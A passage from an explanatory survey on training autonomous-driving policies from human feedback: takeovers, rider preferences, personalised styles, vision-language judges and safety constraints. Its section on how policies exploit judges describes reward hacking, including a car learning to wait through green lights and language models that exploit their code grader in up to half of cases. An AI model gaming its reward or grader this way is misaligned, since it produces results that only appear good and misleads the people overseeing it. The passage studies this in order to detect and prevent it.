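For each moment before a takeover, Ren and colleagues instead make five copies of the recorded trajectory in which the driver's correction starts between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds sooner. They also take the policy's own 32 plans and add three randomly stretched or shrunken copies of each. This gives a wide choice of alternatives, including some for cases where the driver didn't need to intervene.

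Moving a correction changes when it starts but not how harsh it is. Suppose the car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk at 10 m/s, and the driver takes over 15 metres before the crosswalk and brakes at 3.3 m/s². If the same braking starts 1.5 seconds sooner, the car stops just as abruptly, 15 metres short of the crosswalk. Braking at 1.7 m/s² from that earlier point would bring the car to the crosswalk much more pleasantly, but that plan would have to come from the policy's proposals.

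A neural network then scores all the alternatives. It is a reward model in the sense used here, but it learns from takeovers rather than from comparisons. One part of its training favours the alternative closest to the recorded driving, with only a tenth of the usual weight in the six seconds before a takeover. Another part applies only to those six seconds and uses the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{rec}} - \bar{s}}\right)$$

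where $s_{\text{rec}}$ is the score of the recorded trajectory and $\bar{s}$ is a kind of average score for the alternatives. The loss grows as the recorded trajectory's score rises relative to that average. Training therefore lowers the score of driving that led to a takeover, without anyone having to say which alternative was better.

Finally, the policy learns by imitation again, from revised examples. In the six seconds before a takeover, the highest-scoring alternative replaces the recorded trajectory if it scores more than 0.1 points higher. This replacement happened about a third of the time.

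Ren and colleagues tested the policy in 587 difficult scenes they had reconstructed from other takeovers. The simulated car replanned as it drove, while the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths.

| Training | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original policy | 70.9% |
| Imitating the recorded takeovers | 75.3% |
| Training the policy directly on the network's scores | 77.3% |
| Imitating the revised examples | 81.6% |

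They also tried treating the recorded takeover as the winner in the scoring network's preference pairs, as TakeAD does. The resulting policy succeeded in 76.3% of scenes, while their own method succeeded in 81.4% of the same scenes. This is fairly direct evidence that drivers' corrections are poor examples to copy exactly.

The test defined success as producing valid plans and avoiding collisions, so it didn't measure comfort. In one scene, the original policy braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier, at up to 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time. The scoring network learned to give lower scores to the driving before every takeover, including the many that concerned navigation. If a developer used those scores to measure comfort, a smooth ride that missed the correct exit could count as uncomfortable.

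### When riders disagree

In Li and colleagues' classification of takeovers, some drivers take over because the car is too aggressive and others because it is too cautious. A single reward for everyone has to combine these conflicting preferences, and the usual method ignores how strongly people hold them.

Suppose 100 riders compare a brisk car with a gentle one. Sixty slightly prefer the brisk car and forty strongly dislike it. If they rated how much better or worse the brisk ride was, the sixty might answer +1 and the forty −5. The average would be −1.4, so if the scale means the same to everyone, the gentle car is the better choice for the group.

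A preference pair records only which car each rider chose, and 60 of the 100 riders chose the brisk one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward that is $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41, higher for brisk driving. Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. If the starting policy drives briskly half the time and the penalty for departing from it has weight $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the penalised reward drives briskly 98% of the time. The forty riders who hate brisk driving therefore get it on almost every trip.

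Noise in people's answers can help a little, because riders with a slight preference may not answer consistently, while riders with a strong one nearly always will. If the sixty chose the gentle car more than one time in six, and the forty always did, the gentle car would win the count. But a developer can't rely on this inconsistency to measure how much people care.

Takeovers distort the result in the opposite direction. If the 100 people supervised the brisk car, the 40 who strongly disliked it might take over, while the 60 who slightly preferred it would do nothing. With the gentle car, the 60 probably wouldn't care enough to intervene. A policy trained on these takeovers would become gentler, which happens to be right in this example. But if 90 people mildly disliked the gentle car and only 10 strongly disliked the brisk one, the developer would still see takeovers only from the 10.

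Asking riders how strongly they feel would help, although people use rating scales differently. The other option is to adapt the car's driving to each rider instead of looking for one style that suits everyone.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

The obvious way to personalise a car is to copy its owner's driving. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people would want such a car. Fifteen students drove a simulated route with motorway and city sections for 15 to 20 minutes, then returned later to ride along parts of it in four automated cars. One car repeated the student's own driving, one repeated another student's, one was deliberately aggressive, and one was deliberately defensive.

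The students didn't know that one of the driving styles was their own. To keep them from recognising it, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the manoeuvres, and smoothed out jitters caused by the simulator's sensitive steering. They measured how defensive each style was from features such as following distance and speed at junctions.

On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the fifteen preferred a different style for at least one manoeuvre, but they didn't realise this. For each manoeuvre, between 80% and 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% had misidentified it. One student complained that a car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably", when the car was replaying that student's own driving.

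The preference for defensive driving also depended on the situation. It was significant when the car had to change lanes in front of a fast car approaching from behind, and when it stopped at a light and turned left. In an easier lane change behind a slowing car, the students on average chose a style slightly more aggressive than their own, partly because several of them had driven very cautiously there. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, by Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, likewise describes preferred style as depending on the scenario and on how much the person trusts the car.

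Basu and colleagues studied a small group of young students, who could choose from only four driving styles. The students watched a projection screen and felt no motion, so they were reacting to speeds and gaps. In a moving car, they would have felt every hard brake and might well have preferred even gentler driving, but the experiment didn't test this.

The result matters for takeovers because a supervising driver is close to being a passenger until she intervenes, so her decision to step in may reflect how she wants to be driven. But once she has the controls, she drives as she normally does. If Basu and colleagues are right, the timing of her takeover is a better guide to the ride she wants than the driving that follows, although developers most often copy that driving.

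### A car for each driver

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to reproduce individual driving styles. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual trips, then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through 20 situations in CARLA, including overtaking, merging, junctions and pedestrians stepping out.

One network turns each questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a stretch of driving. Training makes a person's questionnaire numbers more similar to the numbers for their own driving than to those for anyone else's. The driving policy then receives the questionnaire numbers as an extra input, and RL rewards it for choosing actions similar to that person's. The reward is based on recorded driving, as in TrajHF, and nobody compares one ride with another.

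The researchers trained the policy on 25 of the drivers and held out five, whose driving styles the system had to predict from the questionnaire alone. They measured success with an *alignment score*. To calculate it, they grouped all the drivers into clusters with similar habits, had the policy drive 12 test routes for each person, and counted how often its driving fell into that person's cluster.

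| Driver | In the training data? | Alignment score | Score of an earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 3 | No | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 4 | No | 0.83 | 0.33 |

With 12 routes, a score of 0.92 means eleven were correct and 0.83 means ten, so the scores for the familiar and unfamiliar drivers differ by one route. This is encouraging because it suggests a car could estimate how someone drives by asking a few questions. But the samples are small, and scores across ten drivers ranged from 0.67 to 1.00. How good a score is also depends on the number of clusters, since guessing between two would get 0.5.

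Wang and colleagues also trained the policy to drive differently for dissimilar people. For each driver, they found the person whose questionnaire numbers were least similar and created artificial examples for that person by scaling the first driver's actions up or down. This probably makes the styles easier to tell apart, which would improve the alignment score even if it exaggerated how people really drive.

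Ten evaluators compared the policy's driving with each person's recordings and rated the similarity out of 10. For the four drivers in the table, the ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for the earlier method. So the system seems to imitate individuals recognisably. Neither measure shows whether these drivers would want to ride in the car, and Basu and colleagues' results suggest that some would find an accurate copy of their own driving too aggressive.

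Drive My Way also lets people change the driving style for a particular trip, with instructions such as "I'm in a rush". A language model converts the instruction into weights and limits for safety, speed and comfort in a handwritten reward, and experts review them. On Bench2Drive, conservative instructions gave a comfort score of 34.6 and an average travel time of 47 seconds, compared with 21.6 and 27 seconds for aggressive ones. Following the style a person asks for can also make the driving worse. In emergency-braking scenes, an aggressive instruction lowered the driving score for driver 1, who already drove fast, from 95 to 84.

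### From the driver's seat to the back seat

A person's driving may still be a useful starting point, even if they don't want an exact copy of it. Fast drivers might want to be driven faster than cautious drivers do, though slower than they drive themselves. Basu and colleagues suggest learning how far each person's preferred style differs from their own driving. A developer could begin with the style that Drive My Way predicts, make it somewhat gentler, and adjust it after each ride. The size of the adjustment would have to depend on the manoeuvre, since the students wanted extra caution in some situations and not in others.

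This wouldn't work for passengers who don't drive, because they have no driving to copy and no takeovers to learn from. They include children and many older or disabled people, who may be among those with the most to gain from automated cars. For them, a developer would need feedback from the ride itself, such as the button presses described earlier.

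## Can a vision-language model judge the ride in people's place?

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and responds in text. A developer can show it a street scene with a planned path drawn on it and ask whether the plan is sensible. Unlike people, a VLM can answer as often as training requires. Waymo released about 1,400 human scores with its validation scenes, but training a policy that tries 16 plans per scene would require that many scores in fewer than 90 scenes.

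Rules can also score any number of plans, but Yang and colleagues note that they often miss context such as the timing of a yield. A VLM may do better because its general training covered many situations that nobody wrote a driving rule for.

How well a judge model reflects people's preferences depends on the labels it was trained on. Some models are trained on human choices between trajectories, and others on rule-based scores or a larger model's judgments. A model's close agreement with its labels is evidence that it reflects people's preferences only if the labels came from people.

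### DriveCritic and its disputed pairs

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) began by applying the second version of NAVSIM's score to the human drivers in the recordings. The drivers averaged 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1. They almost never lost points for collisions, but they often lost them for lane keeping and progress. Drivers fail the lane-keeping rule if they stay more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even to get round a stopped vehicle.

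The researchers then built 5,730 pairs around these two rules. Each pair contained the human's path and one from a large set of ready-made trajectories. In 3,289 pairs, one path strayed from the lane centre and made more progress, while the other kept to the lane. In the remaining 2,441, both paths passed every other test, but the human's made less progress.

The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, discarding any that were too ambiguous, and preferred the human's path in 92% of the lane pairs and 60% of the progress pairs. No person labelled the 4,564 pairs used to train DriveCritic. The researchers assumed that the human's path was better in the lane pairs and used GPT-5 to label the progress pairs from written guidelines. In a check, GPT-5 had matched 82% of the author's labels.

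The judge is an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. It receives a view from three front cameras, an overhead map showing each path, the car's speed and acceleration, and the rule scores for lane keeping and progress. It first learned from 1,100 pairs with explanations that GPT-5 wrote after being given the right answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing correctly.

| Judge | Agreement with the main author |
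| --- | --- |
| NAVSIM's rule score, second version | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 without extra training | 55.2% |
| A network without a language model, trained on the same pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

The rule score did worse than a coin toss because Song and colleagues had looked for scenes where it tends to fail. Its record in ordinary driving is probably much better. Always choosing the human's path would have matched the author in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78%, slightly more than DriveCritic's 76%. DriveCritic's input didn't identify the human's path, so its result is still useful for scenes with no human path to copy. But it may have learned partly to recognise paths that look human. Its choice also changed in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths.

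The human drivers also lost points for comfort, on the test that compares successive plans. Song and colleagues left comfort out because it is subjective and hard to assess by eye. Their overhead maps show positions half a second apart, which would hide most differences in jerk. DriveCritic might help teach a car when to wait or move over, but it was not trained to judge how the manoeuvre should feel.

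### Letting the model choose the rules

VLMs are poor at measuring distances, so Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, split the work. The VLM looks at the scene and chooses which rules apply, and ordinary software does the measuring. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

where $s_m$ is the plan's score on rule $m$, $w_m$ is the rule's weight, and $g_m$ runs from 0 if the rule is irrelevant to 1 if it applies.

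Suppose a child runs out and the car brakes hard. The braking scores 1 for time to collision, 0.4 for progress and 0 for comfort. NAVSIM's original weights for these are 5, 5 and 2 respectively, so the weighted average is 7/12, or 0.58. If the VLM switches off progress and comfort, the average becomes 1.

To train the VLM, the researchers collected human driving that had scored badly on the rules and asked annotators whether it was reasonable. When annotators said yes, the training labels marked the low-scoring rules as irrelevant to that scene. A small version of the judge was much better at telling reasonable from unreasonable driving than the same kind of VLM trained to give a score directly.

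DriveJudge also beat DriveCritic on DriveCritic's own test, by 82.8% to 76.3%. However, Sun and colleagues first removed pairs they considered ambiguous, which left 862. Always choosing the path closer to the human's is correct for 70.5% of them. Removing the 304 progress pairs in which the main author had preferred the human's path would give exactly that count and that percentage. If those were the pairs they removed, the faster path is correct in every remaining progress pair, and the test favours judges that reward progress.

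DriveJudge can allow hard braking when the scene justifies it, which a fixed comfort limit can't do. But it can only switch existing rules on and off. The car that brakes late for a pedestrian passes NAVSIM's comfort rule, so switching that rule on wouldn't penalise it. The annotated clips last two seconds, which is too short to show both the late reaction and the braking that follows. The researchers have not yet used DriveJudge to train a policy.

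### DriveReward and its seven scores

*DriveReward*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi, trains a much smaller judge, with 1 billion parameters, on labels that include no human preferences. The judge takes a front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation instruction and a planned trajectory, then writes out its reasoning before giving seven scores.

| Score | Source of the labels | Result on 5,000 test samples |
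| --- | --- | --- |
| No collision | Simulator | 80.6% correct |
| Staying on the drivable area | Simulator | 81.2% correct |
| Progress | Simulator | Average error of 0.23 |
| Time to collision | Simulator | Not tested |
| Comfort | Simulator | Not tested |
| Following the navigation command | Rule comparing the end point with the human's | 99.9% correct |
| Legality | A larger VLM, Qwen3.5 | 97.6% correct |

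Recorded human driving contains few mistakes, so a judge trained on it alone would have few examples of bad driving to learn from. The dataset therefore pairs each scene with trajectories from other recordings and from planning systems. In one example, the instruction is to go straight, but the added trajectory changes lanes and hits the vehicle ahead. The dataset has about 200,000 samples, and roughly 30% of the trajectories fail to follow the instruction.

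The judge did better than larger VLMs without this training, the best of which got 64% of the collision labels right. But it still got about one collision label in five wrong. Its average error of 0.23 on progress is also large, and would shift a plan's total by about 10 points out of 100 under NAVSIM's original formula. The 97.6% for legality measures agreement with Qwen3.5, whose labels may be wrong. Illegal trajectories were also uncommon in the dataset, so a judge that nearly always answered "legal" might score well too.

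The researchers left comfort out of the test because nearly every trajectory had a comfort score of 1, so testing it would have revealed little. The same problem affects training. A gentle six-second lane change and an uncomfortable one that takes 2.6 seconds both pass NAVSIM's limits, so both get the label 1. The training loss is lowest when the VLM also gives both a 1. Even if the VLM could already tell which was gentler, this training wouldn't encourage it to score them differently. More samples or a larger model wouldn't help, because a judge that matched every label would still give the two lane changes the same score.

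Using the judge's score as the reward for three policies raised their totals on the NAVSIM benchmark by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The score was less useful for choosing among finished plans. When another policy supplied four plans per scene, choosing with the judge raised the total from 90.3 to 90.5, while a perfect selector would have raised it to 93.0.

They also trained a policy for the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive.

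| Reward used in training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| NAVSIM score predicted by the judge | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| NAVSIM score calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules plus the judge's command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Comfort fell by more than half with the judge's reward, and further with each reward that produced better driving scores. The paper doesn't discuss the drop. Part of it may be unavoidable, because a car that gets through more difficult traffic has to brake and swerve more often, as TakeAD argues. The judge's mistakes are unlikely to be the main cause, since comfort fell even more when the reward was the exact score calculated from the rules. A more likely cause is that the NAVSIM score barely increases for a smoother ride once a plan passes the comfort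 test.

### Having a model choose the better path

A VLM can also supply preference pairs instead of a score. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel et al., 2026), from Waymo and Carnegie Mellon University, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without extra training. For each scene, a policy proposed 12 trajectories. Gemini received camera views from the current moment and the previous four seconds, 12 overhead maps each showing one trajectory, and the car's speed and route. It was prompted to consider the scene, the important objects and the likely risks before choosing the best trajectory. Pairing that choice with each of the other 11 gave 11 preference pairs for DPO.

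The trajectories Gemini chose averaged 7.30 on Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, only slightly better than the 7.23 average for the policy's most likely trajectories. Training on Gemini's choices had a larger effect, but only in combination with human data.

| Training | Rater score |
| --- | --- |
| Original policy | 7.29 |
| Gemini's pairs alone | 7.44 |
| Copying the trajectory that people rated highest | 7.84 |
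| Copying, plus pairs from human ratings | 8.01 |
| Copying, plus Gemini's pairs | 8.16 |

The paper reports a gain of 11.94%, from 7.29 to 8.16. Nearly two-thirds of that came from copying trajectories that people had rated highly. Using Gemini's pairs alone also increased the average distance between the policy's trajectories and the one people liked best, from 3.1 metres to 3.8.

Surprisingly, Gemini's pairs added more than the human ones did. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini's pairs gave the policy more varied examples of what to avoid, since human ratings supplied only three pairs per scene. A fairer comparison would use the same number of pairs from each source. The paper also says Gemini's pairs teach the car to drive "safely and comfortably", but it doesn't measure comfort, and comfort isn't one of the rater score's criteria. In its example, a pedestrian has almost finished crossing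 and the new policy proceeds more efficiently than the cautious original, which might please a passenger or alarm them.

Other projects use language models elsewhere in the process. Li and colleagues' survey of reinforcement learning for driving describes AutoReward, in which a language model writes a reward formula and revises it based on training results. This saves the developer work, but the formula can have the same gaps as one written by hand. Gen-Drive, described earlier, trained its reward model on pairs that a VLM helped label. DriveMind uses two VLMs to adjust the reward to the scene.

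### How a policy exploits a judge

A judge that is usually right can still be a bad training target, because the car can learn to exploit its errors. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. In the earlier example, the car learns to creep because the reward model's score for creeping was only a guess.

A hypothetical judge correctly scores early, gentle braking 0.2 higher than late, hard braking. It also scores crawling along an open road 1.0 higher than late braking, because crawling involves little acceleration. The original policy brakes early half the time and late half the time, and crawls once in a thousand drives.

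The formula behind DPO, given earlier, shows the best policy for each weight $\beta$ on the penalty for moving away from the original.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Brakes late | Brakes early | Crawls | Judge's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 68% | 7% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 14% | 84% | 0.87 |

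As the penalty weakens, the car first brakes early more often, then mostly crawls. The judge's average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the last policy was by far the best.

The judge could also have seemed excellent in testing. If the test plans came from the original policy, only one in a thousand would involve crawling, so the mistake would barely affect its accuracy. DriveCritic's 76% accuracy likewise applies to the pairs in its test, and could be much lower on plans from a policy trained against it.

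*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such problems. It proves that some exploitable error is essentially unavoidable when a policy can choose from a large enough range of behaviour. The proof doesn't show how often a policy will learn to exploit the error during training or how much harm that will do.

### Measured cases in driving

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a real case similar to the crawling car, although with a handwritten reward. The reward came from an earlier system called Roach and gives the car credit at every step for being close to a target speed, which is zero at a red light. In the CARLA simulator, lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. The policy sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green light and collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually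 stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down for green lights.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the reward with one based on how much of the route the car completes. Penalties reduce this reward, and a collision ends the drive. The total can't exceed 100% of the route, so the car gains nothing by standing still. However, the reward gives little guidance on how smoothly the car should move.

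*When the Score Becomes the Target* measured how several planners changed after developers optimised them for high benchmark scores. It used NAVSIM's original score and several measures that the score leaves out. One of these, heading jitter, adds up how abruptly the planned path changes direction.

| Planner | NAVSIM score, before and after | Heading jitter in radians, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
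| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Jitter more than tripled in two of the planners. NoRD improved on both measures, so a planner can score higher without its plans getting rougher. But NoRD started from a much lower score and had more ordinary mistakes to fix.

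The score misses jitter partly because NAVSIM's simulated controller smooths each plan before the rules are applied. In ReCogDrive's plans, the average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's forward or backward peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². A real car's controller would also smooth the plan, so a passenger might feel much less jitter than the plan contains. In a closed-loop test of another planner, Plan-R1, the simulated car's peak forward or backward jerk rose by only 0.14 to 0.21 m/s³ after training.

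Other gaps are unrelated to the controller. The researchers made 42 pairs of trajectories that were alike on everything the score measures, except that one car in each pair drove against traffic. These cars travelled nearly 9 metres the wrong way on average, but the scores were almost identical.

These are failures of a rule score rather than a learned judge. But DriveReward's judge learned to predict that same score, so a policy trained with the judge as its reward could exploit the score's gaps as well as the judge's own errors.

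### What developers can do about it

The penalty for straying from the original policy helps, but it can also prevent useful learning. In the crawling example, at $\beta = 0.5$ the car hardly ever crawls but still brakes late 40% of the time. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found the same trade-off in language models that write code. Without a penalty, a model exploited the program that graded its answers in up to about half of cases. A stronger penalty reduced this, but largely by preventing useful learning as well, and the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of where it started.

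Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. A developer could reward a plan according to the lowest score it gets from any of them, so crawling would earn a high reward only if every judge scored it highly. Two judges trained on NAVSIM's comfort labels would both rate the sharp lane change as comfortable, so the second wouldn't help. It may be better to pair a learned judge with a simple rule. Requiring reasonable progress on an open road would rule out crawling, whatever score the judge gave it.

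Reporting the scores separately makes it easier to see when one improves while another gets worse. DriveReward's training clearly improved the driving score on Bench2Drive but reduced comfort, which is visible only because the benchmark reports comfort separately. A pass/fail comfort score can still miss changes in the ride. Plan-R1's comfort result barely changed while its peak jerk rose, so developers also need to report the underlying measurements, preferably including some that the reward doesn't use.

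Fresh human comparisons are the most direct check, because they test the judge on the plans that the new policy makes. Suppose the judge's scores imply that people will prefer the new policy's plan 73% of the time. With 100 comparisons, chance would typically shift the result by 4 or 5 percentage points, so a result near 50% would be strong evidence that the judge was wrong.

Random samples can miss rare failures. At $\beta = 0.5$, the hypothetical car crawls in 0.6% of drives, so 100 random drives would more likely than not include no crawling. Checking the drives that the judge scored highest would reveal it immediately. The developer could then add people's answers to the training data, correct the judge and train the policy again, much as Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while their policies were still training. Some of these checks would have to take place in a moving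 car to also catch a small increase in jerk.

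## Should safety be learned as a preference at all?

A reward model could learn about crashes from people's choices between clips, as it does about comfort, but crashes are so rare that people would seldom see one to reject. The person in danger also may not be the one giving feedback, and a ride can feel safe when it isn't. Developers can instead have software rule out unsafe plans and use people's preferences only to choose among the rest.

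### How often would anyone see a crash?

Suppose developers collect 10,000 four-second clips of a car travelling at 15 m/s, covering 600 km in total. If the policy crashes once every million kilometres, the chance that the set contains a crash is about 0.06%. For a policy that crashes ten times as often, the chance is only 0.6%, so developers almost certainly could not tell from feedback on these clips which policy was safer. To have a 95% chance of including a crash by the safer policy, they would need about 50 million clips. Comparing those in pairs would take about 49,000 hours at seven seconds per comparison, the average in Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing game.

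Serious crashes are about this rare in practice. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, counts 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, which makes about one such crash every 2 million kilometres. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, so crashes that a better policy would have prevented were rarer still. Including minor bumps would help only a little. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars were serious enough to report to the police, so counting every crash would make the set less than five times as large.

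But developers can stage crashes instead of waiting for them. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the racing game, and a person drove in this imitation for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. All the comparisons used clips from this driving. The car they trained never touched the grass while learning, whereas a standard RL algorithm trained in the original game spent about 50,000 steps on it.

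Staged crashes can teach a reward model that crashing is bad, but not how bad. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of an ordinary drive and a crash, and reject the crash every time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 5.8 would produce 1,000 unanimous answers about 5% of the time, and any larger gap would fit the answers better. The comparisons therefore establish only that the crash penalty is at least about 5.8. A reward difference of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the better drive. With a penalty of 5.8, the reward from six slightly more pleasant trips, each better by 1, would outweigh a crash.

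More comparisons hardly help, because establishing a crash penalty of even 20 would take about 1.5 billion unanimous answers. The handwritten junction reward needed a penalty of about 9 million, while a successful crossing was worth only 1.8 more than staying put. Asking people about small risks instead of crashes wouldn't solve this either, because a clip can't show a one-in-a-million chance. Someone therefore has to decide separately how much risk is acceptable.

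### Who bears the risk?

If a car drives through a crosswalk at a steady speed and a pedestrian jumps back, the passenger gets a smooth ride and arrives a few seconds sooner. A reward model trained on passengers' choices could learn to score this above yielding. Asking more passengers would show how their tastes differ, but it wouldn't fix this problem, because the feedback would still come only from people inside the car.

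Futurism describes a cyclist's lawsuit against Waymo that involves a similar conflict. She alleges that a Waymo stopped illegally in a bike lane and that its opening door threw her into a second Waymo, injuring her brain and spine. According to her complaint, the passengers didn't know how to report what had happened, and they left. Stopping in a bike lane is often convenient for passengers, and those who get out without hitting anyone have little reason to mark the stop as bad.

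Regulators can act on behaviour that passengers might never complain about. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports that US federal regulators are investigating many cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo has also issued a safety recall over failures to stop for school buses, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Passing a bus needn't involve braking or swerving, so a passenger looking at her phone might not notice it.

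Developers could also ask people outside the car. They could show the crosswalk scene from the pedestrian's position, or use raters who consider everyone on the road, as Waymo did for its rated dataset. This largely answers the objection that passengers ignore other people, but developers would still have to combine the answers. If four passengers prefer to keep going and one pedestrian wants the car to stop, a simple vote favours the passengers, even though the pedestrian's right of way shouldn't depend on how many people are in the car.

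### A hard stop for children and a hard stop for nothing

Passengers can perceive more or less risk than there really is, and the real danger is difficult to judge from the ride alone. Braking to avoid hitting a child can throw a passenger forward just as hard as braking needlessly on an empty road.

Both kinds of stop have injured people who test robotaxis. TechCrunch examined injury reports that employers had filed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, TechCrunch's data included at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving by cars from Waymo and Amazon-owned Zoox. In one case, a Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work.

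Other stops had no apparent cause. BGR describes a test driver in Phoenix who was unable to work for more than 150 days after a Waymo braked for an unexplained reason, and at least two other incidents of hard braking for no clear reason. Zoox's test drivers described repeated abrupt stops, some for debris that wasn't there. Others happened when the automated system shut itself down because of an internal fault.

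Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox said that it takes worker injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Gizmodo notes that injuries rose as the companies, particularly Waymo, expanded their testing, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean the braking got worse. The reports cover only employees, so they don't show how often passengers are hurt this way.

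Suppose the stop for children and a stop for nothing both reach a deceleration of 8 m/s². NAVSIM's comfort rule would fail both, because its limit is about 4 m/s². A reward model given only the car's trajectory would also score them equally. Adding the car's list of detected objects might not help, because if the car braked for debris that didn't exist, the list would include that debris and the stop would score well. The test driver can see that the road is empty, so her feedback adds information that the car doesn't have.

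But a penalty for needless stops also affects the necessary ones, because the car often can't be sure what it has detected. Suppose a hard stop costs 1 point, hitting a child costs $C$, and braking always prevents the collision. If the probability that the child is real is $p$, the car should brake when

$$pC > 1$$

With the penalty of 5.8 that 1,000 comparisons could establish, the car would brake only if it estimated more than a 17% chance that there was a child. A penalty of 10,000 would lower that threshold to 0.01%, and the car would probably stop for many shadows and plastic bags.

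Those extra stops can injure people inside the car, as the test drivers' cases show, and people behind it. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Zoox after two motorcycles ran into the back of Zoox cars that had braked suddenly, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Zoox recalled its cars in 2025 and says it fixed the defect, according to SlashGear, but its test drivers said in July 2026 that the cars they were testing still braked too hard. A developer therefore can't treat hard braking as a comfort problem that safety always overrides. Changing $C$ reduces one kind of injury but increases another, while better detection could reduce both.

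### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

*Constrained training* replaces the penalty with a limit on how often something bad may happen. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a version for language models. It trains a reward model on people's judgements of which answer is more helpful, and a separate *cost model* on their judgements of which is more harmful. People also mark whether each answer is safe, and training pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. This gives the cost a fixed zero point, which comparisons alone can't provide. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out, training then looks for the policy that solves

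$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[c(x,y)\right] \le d$$

The first part is the usual RLHF objective. The new part requires the average cost $c$ to stay at or below a limit $d$. For a car, $\hat r$ could come from riders' comparisons, while $c$ could come from another learned model or from a rule, such as one that sets $c$ to 1 if a pedestrian has to jump back and 0 otherwise.

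Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk where someone is waiting, and it has two possible plans.

| Plan | Riders' reward | How often the pedestrian has to jump back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive on | 2.0 | 2% |
| Slow down early | 1.2 | 0.1% |

The difference in reward means that 69% of riders prefer to drive on. With a fixed penalty of 10 each time a pedestrian jumps back, driving on scores $2.0 - 10 \times 0.02 = 1.8$ and slowing down scores 1.19, so the policy still drives on. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on robot training, criticises fixed penalties for this reason, because a plan with a high enough reward can still score highest even when it breaks the safety limit.

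Now suppose the developer sets the limit at 0.5%, which is far too lax for a real car but keeps the arithmetic simple. Constrained training starts with some penalty $\lambda$ and adjusts it after each batch of practice:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{measured rate} - d)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. While the car drives on, the measured rate is 2%, above the 0.5% limit, so the penalty keeps rising. Once it passes about 42, slowing down has the higher score. The developer only has to choose the limit, which is much easier to explain to a regulator or a pedestrian than a penalty of 42.

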